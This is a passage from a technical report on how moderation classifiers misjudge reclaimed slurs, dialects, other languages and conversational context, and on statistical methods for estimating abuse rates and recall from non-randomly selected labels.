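| Llama 3 | yes | the only agreement above chance on the n-word, with a kappa of 0.04 | fell |
| WildChat | yes | agreement no better than chance on the n-word | fell |
| ShieldGemma | no | F1 of 0.45 | rose to 0.64 |
| Llama Guard 3 | no | F1 only 0.01 above Llama 3 | not tested |
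| WildGuard | no | flagged every reclaimed post, for an F1 of 0 | not tested |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | unclear | often gave reclaimed posts high hate or harassment scores | rose |

OpenAI's moderation model returns only scores, so the labels and written explanations that the audit attributes to it probably came from another model.

Agreement with the community's majority was low, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30 over all three slurs. It was highest for the b-word, which all kinds of people use casually, and lowest for the n-word. Labeling every post "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's model, both with definitions added, did better.

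Definitions helped some models and hurt others. For ShieldGemma, the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model also became more lenient towards real abuse. For the general models, the new prompt both defined the terms and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the group, as the annotators had done. The original prompt did not specify the author's identity, so some outputs counted as errors may have been reasonable without that information.

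The labels limit what anyone can conclude about the models. Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the homophobic slur and 0.21 for the b-word. If $k$ people label each post, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates how closely their average vote would correlate with that of another $k$ people:

$$r_k = \frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

With five people, this gives about 0.24 for the n-word and 0.57 for the b-word. A second panel would therefore often have reached a different majority on the n-word posts, and no model could have matched both panels well. Treating "neither" as derogatory adds more noise, because a post that only discusses the word expresses neither pride nor closeness.

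The audit is also weak evidence about rates in real traffic or about the newest models, because the dataset's creators picked posts that a toxicity classifier had scored very high or very low, and the general models tested are several generations old. It does show that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, used as supplied, are poor at telling these uses apart, so a team that screens with them should expect many reclaimed uses in its queue.

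### Dialects of English

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, August 2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. The audit used 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English, and GPT-5.4 translated each into five dialects. The table shows how often three filters flagged prompts of one kind.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T, harmless prompts | LatentGuard, harmful prompts | OpenAI, harmful prompts |
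|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T, a small open classifier, gave a description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it a score of 0.07, but a score of 0.69 when the description was rewritten to imitate African American English. OpenAI's moderation model flagged almost no harmless prompts in any variety of English, but it missed more harmful prompts in dialect than in standard English. It would send annotators 30 out of 100 harmful prompts written in standard English, and 25 if the same prompts were written in Jamaican English.

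LatentGuard flagged more harmless prompts in three of the dialects, by three to five percentage points. This is a clearer sign of a problem than the increase in flagged harmful prompts, which is higher recall, although Kim and colleagues describe LatentGuard's results as over-flagging.

The researchers tested whether the filters were reacting to dialect or just to unusual text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until a language model's embeddings had moved as far as they did for the dialect version. The typos hardly changed how often NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts, so dialect itself seems to be responsible there. For OpenAI's model, recall fell by 4.6 points in the Jamaican comparison, and typos alone lowered it by 2.8. More than half of the drop may therefore have come from a general weakness with unusual spelling.

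A machine translated these image prompts, and no speaker of the dialects checked them. The size of each effect may differ a lot in chat. The more useful finding for pre-screening is that two models can err in opposite directions on the same dialect, so a team has to measure the errors of the model it uses.

A chatbot's refusals are also an unsafe substitute for a moderation score. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two open models almost never refused requests with instructions in African American or Singaporean English. The models refused more often when a user writing standard English said he was Black. A team that used refusals to find sensitive conversations would find fewer from people who write in these dialects.

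### Other languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages. Sabadin and Harding are co-founders of Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, and Kingston advises the company. They argue that systems should judge what a message does instead of which words it contains, the approach Tuteliq works on. The researchers used public data and none of the company's products, and released their code and outputs.

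The test cases come from HateCheck and its multilingual version, for which native speakers wrote short examples to expose specific weaknesses. The harmless cases resemble hate because they include things like quoted slurs, negated insults and swearing for emphasis. The hateful cases contain no slurs, swearing or open insults. The table shows the results for a word list and two guard models in four of the languages.

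| Language | Word list: harmless flagged / hateful missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged / hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged / hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% / 61% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| German | 31% / 83% | 31% / 16% | 65% / 6% |
| Arabic | 4% / 100% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% / 100% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

The word list had no false positives in Hindi because its Hindi entries are in another script and could not match anything. Judged by false positives alone, it would seem to treat Hindi speakers best. Qwen3Guard's low false positive rate in Hindi is also misleading, since the model missed 77% of the hateful cases.

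Changing the cut-off would not solve this. Sabadin and colleagues also measured the chance that a model scores a random hateful case higher than a random harmless one, which would be 50% if it were guessing. PolyGuard reached 87% in English, but both guard models in the table scored only 54% in Hindi. When a model ranks messages this badly, annotators find barely more hateful messages near the top of the list than they would in a random sample.

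These cases are much harder than ordinary traffic, so the percentages do not predict how many of a team's messages would be wrongly flagged. Both guard models were also built to judge chatbot requests under a broad safety policy, which may justify some of their flags. The comparison between languages is more informative. The larger Qwen3Guard was far better than a small version in nine languages but hardly better in Arabic or Hindi, so upgrading a model can improve the average while barely helping speakers of some languages.

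### When the meaning depends on context

The same sentence can be harmful or harmless depending on who says it, to whom, and what was said before it. A moderation model that scores each message on its own doesn't receive this information.

Friends often insult each other affectionately. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which a toxicity model scored many well-known drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because it classed playful rudeness as hostility. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026) used a custom insult detector because existing models flagged many comments that human annotators did not consider insults. In a chat log, the reply is often the best evidence of whether an insult is friendly. "You absolute idiot" is probably banter if the other person laughs, but probably not if they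 reply "please stop messaging me".

People also repeat hateful words to object to them. The smaller Qwen3Guard flagged about two thirds of the English cases that quoted or mentioned hate to argue against it. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022) reports that, among replies to other comments that contained a hateful word, 45% were hateful and 19% opposed hate. A training set in which hateful words appear only in hateful replies would push a model towards treating victims and their defenders as abusers.

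Fiction and role-play are especially common in chatbot logs. Markov and colleagues give the example of "I will kill you", which their policy counts as violence although it may be acceptable in a story. A user may start a crime story in the first message and write a villain's lines in the next fifty, each of which looks like a threat on its own. Fiction can still be harmful, since someone can ask for working instructions in the form of a scene. Annotators therefore need the message that set up the story, and the written policy has to specify which content remains a violation in fiction.

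Sarcasm can reverse the meaning of a sentence without changing a word, and even people who can read the full conversation may disagree about it. Chance and colleagues cite a comparison of annotators in several countries, who disagreed substantially about hate speech, partly because they interpreted sarcasm differently.

Other messages look harmless alone but become threatening in context. Sabadin and colleagues use the example "don't tell your mum about our chats". This is innocent if an older sibling planning a surprise present sends it to a 13-year-old, but it may be grooming if the sender is an unknown adult. No cut-off on a single-message score can separate the two cases. The researchers know of no public dataset with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams, so there is little evidence on how well current models handle them.

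### What earlier messages change

Experiments agree that showing people the conversation changes their labels, but they disagree about the direction.

| Material | Labelled toxic or abusive without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia discussion comments | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Tweets | 18% | 10% |
| Replies to news comments | 7.2% | 1.2% |

The Wikipedia result comes from *Toxicity Detection* (2020), in which one group of annotators saw the parent comment and another did not. The rise was from 11 to 16 comments, out of only 250. The result for tweets comes from *Graphically Speaking* (2025), which covers 8,000 tweets and the full thread before each. Yue and Vance report the result for news replies. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), context also mostly changed labels from toxic to non-toxic, because the surrounding conversation was usually positive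 or neutral.

Context can change a comment's label in either direction. A rude word may be harmless in a friendly thread, and a mild reply may turn out to endorse something vile when the thread is hostile. These changes can cancel out, so the overall percentage of comments with a given label can hide many of them. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, seeing the parent comment changed labels from hate to opposing hate in 8.4% of cases and from opposing hate to hate in 18.7%.

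More context does not always help annotators. In the Wikipedia experiment, workers who received several earlier comments tended to ignore all of them. The researchers went back to showing only the parent comment and the title, and asked whether the parent was more, less or equally toxic, which forced people to read it. A team that shows ten earlier messages could ask a similar question about them.

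Models gain less from context than people do. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and finds that titles, usernames or previous comments sometimes raised F1 by two to six percentage points. In other experiments, general context made no difference or made the models worse. Most of what comes before a message has nothing to do with whether the message is abusive, and a classifier trained on a few thousand examples may learn from the irrelevant parts.

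Current language models can also misread the context they receive. When Yue and Vance showed Haiku the parent comment, its false positives became more concentrated in deep replies. Compared with human labels, Haiku overestimated the rise in toxicity per level of reply depth by 1.29 percentage points without the parent comment and 1.59 with it. Haiku flagged 69% of toxic replies when the parent was also toxic, compared with 73% when it was not. For the open model Qwen2.5, the figures were 17% and 27%. These models may therefore miss more abuse in heated arguments, where it is most likely.

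*Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) is more encouraging. Twenty-six teenagers donated their Instagram messages for the study, and annotators found harassment in 40 of the 7,525 messages in the test set. The researchers gave Llama 4 each message with the 50 before it, then ran the model again to recheck every message it had flagged.

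| System | Harassing messages found | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 with 50 earlier messages | 24 of 40 | 109 | 18% |
| Combination of 30 trained classifiers | 16 of 40 | 82 | 16% |
| toxic-bert, single messages | 13 of 40 | 135 | 9% |

The first run was too sensitive to slang, jokes and emotional exchanges, and it produced 156 false positives. The second run reduced these to 109, but it may also have discarded some real harassment, since the messages the system missed were often indirect, such as someone saying how long they had loathed a person.

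The comparison changes both the model and the context, so it does not show that context caused the improvement. The researchers also adjusted their prompts using results on the same test messages, which makes Llama 4's figures somewhat optimistic. The labels are also uncertain, because two annotators agreed on 97.2% of messages but had a kappa of only 0.11, meaning they rarely agreed about which messages were harassment. Adding the full conversation made toxic-bert's results worse. A team should therefore test context with its own model before paying to process 50 extra messages for each one it scores.

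### How selection and labelling errors compound

An invented example shows how uneven false positives can affect a labelling queue. One group of users sends 90,000 messages and another sends 10,000. In both groups, 0.5% of messages are harmful, and the model finds 80% of them. But it wrongly flags 2% of the larger group's harmless messages and 4% of the smaller group's.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
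|---|---|---|
| Messages | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Positives | 450 | 50 |
| Positives flagged | 360 | 40 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 1,791 | 398 |
| Total flagged | 2,151 | 438 |
| Precision | 16.7% | 9.1% |

Members of the smaller group are no more abusive than anyone else and send 10% of the messages, but they account for 438 of the 2,589 messages in the queue, or 17%.

Now suppose that annotators misread the same dialect or slang as the model and wrongly confirm half of the smaller group's 398 false positives. The group then has 239 positive labels, of which 199, or 83%, are wrong. If the annotators label the larger group correctly, 0.4% of its messages get a positive label, compared with 2.4% of the smaller group's. The labels make the smaller group look six times as abusive, although the true rates are equal.

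Random labelling would not have prevented the misreading. If annotators labelled all 10,000 of the smaller group's messages and made the same 199 mistakes, 199 of their 249 positive labels (80%) would still be wrong. But a random batch of 2,589 messages from both groups would contain only about five of those mistakes, while the flagged batch contains all 199. Pre-screening concentrates the messages that the model wrongly flags, which does the most damage when annotators misread them too.

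The next model then trains on 199 examples of ordinary speech labeled as abuse. If this doubled the smaller group's false positive rate to 8%, and nothing else changed, the group would supply 28% of the next queue. This would probably get past both OpenAI's split-half check and auditors who understand the dialect no better than the annotators.

Correct labelling reverses the effect, because the same 398 messages become examples of harmless speech that the model mistakes for abuse, which are the most useful for improving it. Nearly every message in this part of the queue would be such an example, compared with one in 25 in a random sample of the group's messages. A model biased against a dialect is therefore an efficient tool for collecting the data to correct that bias, but only if the annotators understand the dialect.

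### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The obvious response is to hire annotators from the community, which is supported by the fact that annotators changed their labels when they knew a tweet's likely dialect. But community members can still disagree, as the slur dataset shows. Native speakers can also make mistakes. In the French part of HateCheck, they labelled as hateful 55% of the cases the test defines as harmless. A team should therefore have several community members label each disputed message, instead of relying on one person to represent the group.

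It also helps to ask annotators what their answer depends on. Chance and colleagues asked whether a post deserved reporting if its author belonged to the group, and again if the author did not. A team could similarly label slurs as harmful from anyone, harmful only from an outsider, or harmless. More context about the speaker would be useful for messages with the second label, and a model that sees only the text should not learn a confident answer for them.

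Explaining the problem to a language model in its prompt is much cheaper, but the results are poor. Definitions of reclaimed use raised F1 for some models and lowered it for others. When Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, the false rise in toxicity with reply depth grew by 0.26 percentage points per level. Letting the model reason at length added 0.83 points. A new instruction may therefore need as much testing as a new model.

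Paired examples have somewhat better support. Adding 69,000 synthetic sentences raised OpenAI's overall measure of hate detection from 0.417 to 0.551, although labels from real traffic later helped far more. Markov and colleagues write that the sentences also reduced the bias against phrases such as "black women" to some degree, but they give no figure for the reduction.

OpenAI's templates cover only the names of groups, so they don't help with grammar, slang or reclaimed slurs. Pairs of harmless and abusive examples for those have to come from people who use the language. HateCheck pairs "We fought hard for queer rights" with a sentence that uses "queer" as an insult. A team can build such pairs from its own queue by matching each corrected false positive with a true positive that contains the same word.

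A small amount of dialect training data may remove most of the difference in false positive rates between dialects and standard English. Kim and colleagues retrained the kind of small model behind NSFW-T with different shares of dialect prompts. When every training prompt was in standard English, the false positive rate for a dialect differed from the standard rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. When 1% of the prompts were in dialect (about 40 of roughly 4,150), the difference fell to about 0.1 points.

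Chat will probably need far more than that, because the harmless prompts in this experiment all came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a collection of risky requests. A model could tell them apart by style, and it reached nearly 100% accuracy. The result still suggests reserving some places in each batch for dialects that the training data lacks. When only 0.5% of prompts were in dialect, training on equal numbers of prompts from every dialect also helped somewhat, although results varied widely between runs.

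Judging any of these remedies requires error rates for each group. Those rates must cover misses as well as false positives, since the Hindi results look excellent on false positives alone. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that when the usual error rate is 10%, a test needs about 200 cases per group to detect a rate 10 percentage points higher, and about 800 to detect one five points higher. That many harmless messages are easy to collect, but the smaller group in the example has only 50 positives. Testing its recall would require examples written for the purpose or positives from several months of logs.

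Small tests of many groups also produce large gaps by chance. If a model had a 10% error rate for each of ten groups, and the team tested 100 cases from each, the measured error rates of the best and worst groups would still differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the results between groups many times and checking whether the observed gap is larger than most of the shuffled ones.

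Many teams do not know which groups their users belong to, and guessing from someone's writing raises privacy problems. They can compare languages or regions instead, or have speakers of a dialect rewrite a few hundred test messages in it. Even without labels, a team can see that the model flags 4.4% of messages in one region and 2.4% in another. Labelling a sample of the flagged messages from both regions shows whether the difference comes from more abuse or more mistakes.

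A team that finds such a difference could raise the cut-off for the affected group, but the model would then miss more of that group's positives. In the invented example, suppose that scores for positives and negatives each follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the smaller group's harmless messages score a little higher than the larger group's. A higher cut-off for the smaller group could lower its false positive rate from 4% to 2%, matching the larger group's rate. But the model would then find only about 70% of the smaller group's positives instead of 80%, and the number missed would rise from 10 to 15.

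Those five messages may be threats against members of the same group, since people often talk most with others who share their language or dialect. They would also be missing from the next training set, so the model would become worse at recognising abuse in that dialect. If the model already misses harmful messages more often in dialect, as OpenAI's did in the image-prompt audit, a higher cut-off would widen the gap.

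A system that blocks messages automatically faces a dilemma here, because every false positive silences someone. In pre-screening, a false positive takes thirty seconds of an annotator's time and somewhat reduces the user's privacy. Halving the smaller group's false positive rate would save less than two hours of labelling in this example. The team is better off keeping the lower cut-off and spending that time on annotators who can read the messages correctly.

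## Estimating rates and errors from labels not drawn at random

The batch of 2,000 messages planned for the invented log should contain about 262 positives, or 13%, while only 0.1% of the log is positive. The batch is useful for training, but using its 13% as the rate of abuse in real traffic would overestimate that rate by a factor of 130. Error rates measured on the batch would also be misleading. A team can still use these labels to estimate the abuse rate and error rates in real traffic if it knows how likely each message was to be chosen.

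### What a test set of flagged messages hides

Suppose a team tests a new model on the 20,780 messages that its old model flagged. The new model finds 780 of the 800 positives among them. It would also find 150 of the 200 positives that the old model missed, but the test set includes none of those 200.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on the flagged messages | 100% | 97.5% |
| Recall on the whole log | 80% | 93% |

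The new model looks worse even though it is better, because the test set omits the harmful messages that the old model missed, including those the new model catches. The comparison of false positives is biased in the new model's favor, because the test set contains every harmless message that the old model wrongly flagged but none that only the new model flags.

Published statistics can have the same gap. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, it found over 97% before users reported it, but acknowledged that this figure does not show what it missed. Meta's *Precision* describes measuring the share of enforcement actions that were correct. The company estimates this share from samples of content it acted on, so the estimate does not cover misses either.

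### Weighting each label

If a message had a 1 in 50 chance of being labelled, it stands for about 50 messages like it. The weighted estimate therefore counts each labelled positive as one divided by its inclusion probability $\pi_i$:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{labelled}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, and $\hat{T}$ is the estimated number of positives in the log. To see why this works, let $Z_i$ be 1 if the team labels message $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $Z_i$ over many repeated draws is $\pi_i$, so the average estimate is

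$$E[\hat{T}] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} E[Z_i]\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

which is the true number of positives. The moderation model's accuracy plays no part in this argument.

Suppose the team labels 1,000 random messages from the 20,780 that the model flagged and 1,000 from the 979,220 others. Each flagged label counts for 20.78 messages and each unflagged label for 979.22. The team can expect about 38 positives among the flagged labels, which puts the number of flagged positives at about 800. Among the unflagged labels it can expect 0.2, so the estimate depends heavily on whether one happens to turn up:

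| Positives among the unflagged labels | Chance | Estimated total | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.5% | 800 | 100% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 1,780 | 45% |
| 2 or more | 1.8% | 2,760 or more | 29% or less |

The estimates average 1,000, which is correct, but a single estimate will rarely be close to it. The standard error, which measures how far estimates typically fall from their average, is about 460. Labelling 2,000 messages at random from the whole log would be worse, with a standard error of about 710.

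### Sampling by score band

The estimate jumps because one label stands for 979 messages, some with scores just below the cut-off and others with scores near zero. Splitting the log into narrower score bands lets the team label more heavily where missed positives are likely. If band $h$ contains $N_h$ messages and a share $p_h$ of them are positives, the most precise way to divide $n$ labels is

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h\sigma_h}{\sum_k N_k\sigma_k}, \qquad \sigma_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

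A band gets more labels if it is large or if its messages are hard to predict. Using the three cut-offs from earlier, 2,000 labels would be divided like this:

| Score band | Messages | Positives | Labels | Messages per label | Positives expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the high cut-off | 1,299 | 300 | 71 | 18 | 16 |
| Middle to high | 19,481 | 500 | 401 | 49 | 10 |
| Low to middle | 379,800 | 180 | 1,077 | 353 | 0.5 |
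| Below the low cut-off | 599,420 | 20 | 451 | 1,329 | 0.02 |

A positive drawn by chance from just below the middle cut-off now adds 353 to the estimate instead of 979. A positive from the lowest band would add 1,329, but there is only about a 1.5% chance of drawing one. The standard error falls to about 340. Random sampling would need about 8,500 labels to match that.

The team doesn't know $p_h$ in advance. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) recommends first labelling a small pilot sample in each band. The method adds one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each pilot, so that a band with no positives in its pilot still gets some labels afterwards. In a simulation on news comments, the best settings needed up to half as many labels as random sampling.

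Wei and colleagues also tried the method on six Reddit forums, looking for personal attacks among comments that moderators had left up. They split the comments into eight equal-sized bands and collected 50 pilot labels in each. They estimated that the method would need 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision, even though the model scoring the comments was trained on a different forum.

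The attacks made up 1.5% to 7% of those comments, and equal-sized bands are less suitable for rarer content. In the invented log, the top eighth would contain 125,000 messages, with all 20,780 flagged ones mixed in with the rest. A team looking for rare content should make the top bands much smaller.

*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how Google samples YouTube videos by classifier score to estimate how many break the site's rules. The weighted estimate works best when each item's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of its probability of being a positive. A message with a 25% probability should therefore be 50 times as likely to be sampled as one with a 0.01% probability, even though it is 2,500 times as likely to be a positive.

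Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate worse, because the few positives with low scores then carry very large weights. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest found that selecting items in proportion to their scores narrowed the confidence interval by about 46% compared with ignoring the scores. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

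Drawing some of the conversations at random limits how large the weights can get. If a fifth are drawn at random, no label can count for more than five times what it would in a fully random sample. Liu suggests drawing between 10% and 50% at random. At YouTube, sampling by score more than tripled the number of positives in the samples and narrowed the confidence intervals by over 30%.

The usual confidence interval can be far too narrow when a low-scoring band yields no positives, because the formula then treats that band as certain to contain none. In one of Liu's examples, this made the standard error 40% too small on average. With the two samples of 1,000 from the invented log, the standard error would appear to be about 126 instead of 460. Liu recommends using no more than about five to ten bands and calculating the stratified Wilson interval, which in effect adds a few imaginary labels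 to each band.

### Estimating recall

To estimate recall, the team divides the weighted number of positives that the model flags by the weighted number of all positives:

$$\widehat{\text{recall}} = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{labelled}} y_i\,d_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{labelled}} y_i/\pi_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if the model flags message $i$. The weights depend only on how the team chose the messages, so the same labels can test any model, including one trained years later, as long as the team keeps them out of that model's training data.

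For very rare content, recall remains uncertain even when the team samples by score band. If the team split all 2,000 labels between the two bands below the middle cut-off, its estimate of the number of missed positives would still have a standard error of about 260, when the true number is 200. Pooling ten such rounds would reduce the standard error to about 83. An interval centred on the true values would then put recall between roughly 69% and 96%, assuming the team already knew the number of flagged positives.

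Accuracy is much easier to estimate, but it is as uninformative for models as for annotators. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation without defining the term. Wei and colleagues built a ten-keyword filter that was nearly 95% accurate on the news comments but found only 33% of the toxic ones.

### How weights multiply labelling mistakes

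The weighted estimate assumes that the labels are correct. If annotators find a share $r$ of the true positives and wrongly mark a share $f$ of the negatives as positive, the measured prevalence is

$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\,\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the true prevalence. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.1%, $r$ is 90% and $f$ is only 0.1%. The measured prevalence is then about 0.19%, nearly double the true one. Missing a tenth of the positives matters much less than wrongly marking one harmless message in a thousand.

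At that error rate, the sample of 1,000 unflagged messages would produce one false positive on average, which would add 979 to the estimated total. The team should therefore have a second person check every positive from a low-scoring band before calculating any estimates. Pinterest, which uses a language model for most of its labels, sends the positives that most influence an estimate to policy experts when the estimate changes unexpectedly.

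If the team knows $r$ and $f$ from a separate check, it can solve the equation for the true prevalence:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{measured}} - f}{r - f}$$

With the numbers above, this gives (0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%. For rare content, the correction needs a very precise value of $f$. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once $f$ reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. They estimate the error rates on a sample drawn with the same probabilities as the rest, because labellers may make more mistakes on high-risk content.

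### Correcting the model's scores with random labels

The methods so far use the scores only to choose which messages to label. Prediction-powered inference also includes them in the estimate. As Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe it, the method averages the model's predictions over a large unlabelled set and then subtracts their average error on a smaller labelled sample:

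$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_j) - y_j\bigr)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score of message $x$, the $N$ messages $\tilde{x}_i$ are unlabelled, and the $n$ messages $x_j$ are a random sample with labels $y_j$.

Suppose the scores for a fairly common category average 4.0% over 1,000,000 messages. The team labels 2,000 random messages, whose scores average 3.7%, and finds that 60 of them, or 3.0%, are positives. The scores are 0.7 percentage points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 4.0% − 0.7%, or 3.3%. This is higher than the 3.0% from the labels alone because the sampled messages happened to score lower than the full log, so they probably contained a smaller share of positives too.

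The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-y}$ is the variance of the scores' errors and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the scores. With labels alone, the margin in this example is 0.75 percentage points. If the errors vary half as much as the labels do, it falls to 0.53, which would otherwise take twice as many labels.

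A poor model doesn't bias the estimate, but it can make it less precise. Suppose every flagged message in the invented log scores 0.8 and every other message scores 0. Because over 96% of the flagged messages are negatives, the model's errors vary far more than the labels do. The team would need about 13 times as many random labels for the same precision as it would if it ignored the scores.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that multiplies every score in the formula by a number $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the scores, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. In the invented log, the best value is about 0.05, which saves only about 3% of the labels. For rare content, using the scores to choose what to label therefore helps far more than using them to adjust a random sample.

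A model must not be trained on the labels used to correct its estimates, because its errors on those messages would be unusually small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows with housing prices that reusing training data makes confidence intervals too narrow. A team with few labels can split them into several parts and score each part with a model trained on the others.

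The method can also use labels from a selected batch, as long as every message had a known, positive chance of selection. The team then weights each correction:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{labelled}} \frac{y_i - f(x_i)}{\pi_i}$$

In this version, the average score covers the whole log, including the labelled messages.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, label mostly the items where the model is unsure, while keeping valid confidence intervals. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that the estimates can become very noisy if the model's uncertainty is a poor guide to its errors. A moderation model that confidently overlooks a form of abuse has this problem. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address it by learning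 a smoother rule for turning uncertainty into a chance of selection.

### Selection methods that cannot be corrected

Some common ways of choosing messages give part of the log no chance of selection, and weighting the sample cannot correct for that.

- **Keyword search** excludes every message without a listed word. Silcock and Löwe point out that this rules out the statistical corrections researchers would otherwise use.
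- **A hard cut-off** excludes everything below it, such as the 200 positives below the middle cut-off in the invented log.
- **Taking the highest scores** gives the chosen messages a 100% chance and all others none. Every weight is 1, so a batch of the top 2,000 messages would put the number of positives at about 318 instead of 1,000.

Such labels can still describe the part of the log they came from. For example, a random sample of flagged messages gives a sound estimate of the model's precision. Teams can also keep using keywords if they treat the matching messages as a separate band, draw at random from it, and also draw from the remaining messages.

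User reports raise a different problem because any message might be reported, but nobody knows how likely that is. A team can also put reported messages in a separate band, as long as it finalizes the list of those messages before drawing the sample.

Missing labels can bias an estimate even when the sample is well designed. If annotators skip the most disturbing messages, or positives take longer to review, an estimate based on the finished labels will be too low. To correct for this, Liu calculates the share of positives among the completed labels in each band, then weights the bands by their size in the log. This works if, within a band, positives and negatives are equally likely to be missing. Otherwise the team has to wait for the remaining labels or find out why they are missing.

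### Choosing test items where the model is likely to be wrong

Active testing applies the same idea to measuring a model's errors. A second model, the surrogate, predicts which items the tested model will probably get wrong, and the team labels more of those. Weights then correct for the selection. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for items chosen one after another from a pool of $N$, up to a total of $M$:

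$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m L_m, \qquad w_m = 1 + \left(\frac{u_m}{q_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

Here $L_m$ is the tested model's loss on the item chosen at step $m$, and $q_m$ is the probability of choosing that item at that step. The loss grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. If all the remaining items were equally likely to be chosen, $q_m$ would equal $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$, and every weight would be 1. In a large pool, an item twice as likely as average to be chosen gets a weight of about 1/2.

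*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation needed for active testing enough to make it practical for large models. Earlier versions retrained the surrogate after each new label. The new surrogate is a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and it isn't updated as more labels arrive. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model ten times its size.

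The main comparison tested four versions of Llama 2 on four classification tasks with up to 400 labels. One task was to identify hate speech in posts from a white supremacist forum. Across all the combinations, active testing reduced the squared error of the estimated loss by a median of 32% compared with random test items. Because this is squared error, random testing would need roughly 50% more labels to do as well.

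The method failed in one case, on the sentiment of film reviews, because many labels were wrong. A capable model often disagrees with a wrong label, so its loss on that item is high. When the researchers removed the 136 reviews with the highest losses, about two thirds of which had wrong labels, the problem disappeared. Labels for abuse are often disputed, so a moderation team should have a second person check high-loss items before counting them as model errors. The team shouldn't delete them all, because some are real model errors.

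The hate speech dataset was 11% positive, and the experiments measured average loss over all items. So the experiments do not show how much active testing would help estimate recall when one message in a thousand is positive.

### Whether to weight the training data

Training on selected labels also introduces a statistical bias, because the mix of selected messages differs from real traffic. A team could correct this by multiplying each example's loss by its weight. Farquhar and colleagues found that this helps simple models such as linear regression, where every example affects the whole fitted line. For neural networks trained on relatively little data, they found that the correction was often useless or harmful, because the bias helped the networks generalise.

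In the batch of 2,000, the team labels every uncertain message, so each has a weight of 1, while an unflagged message from the random share has a weight of about 2,500. That single message would count for more in training than all 400 uncertain ones together. Since most moderation models are neural networks, teams should normally train without these weights and keep them for estimating rates and errors. Training on a batch with so many positives will push the model's scores up, so the team has to recalibrate the scores for real traffic.

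### Platforms that publish their estimates

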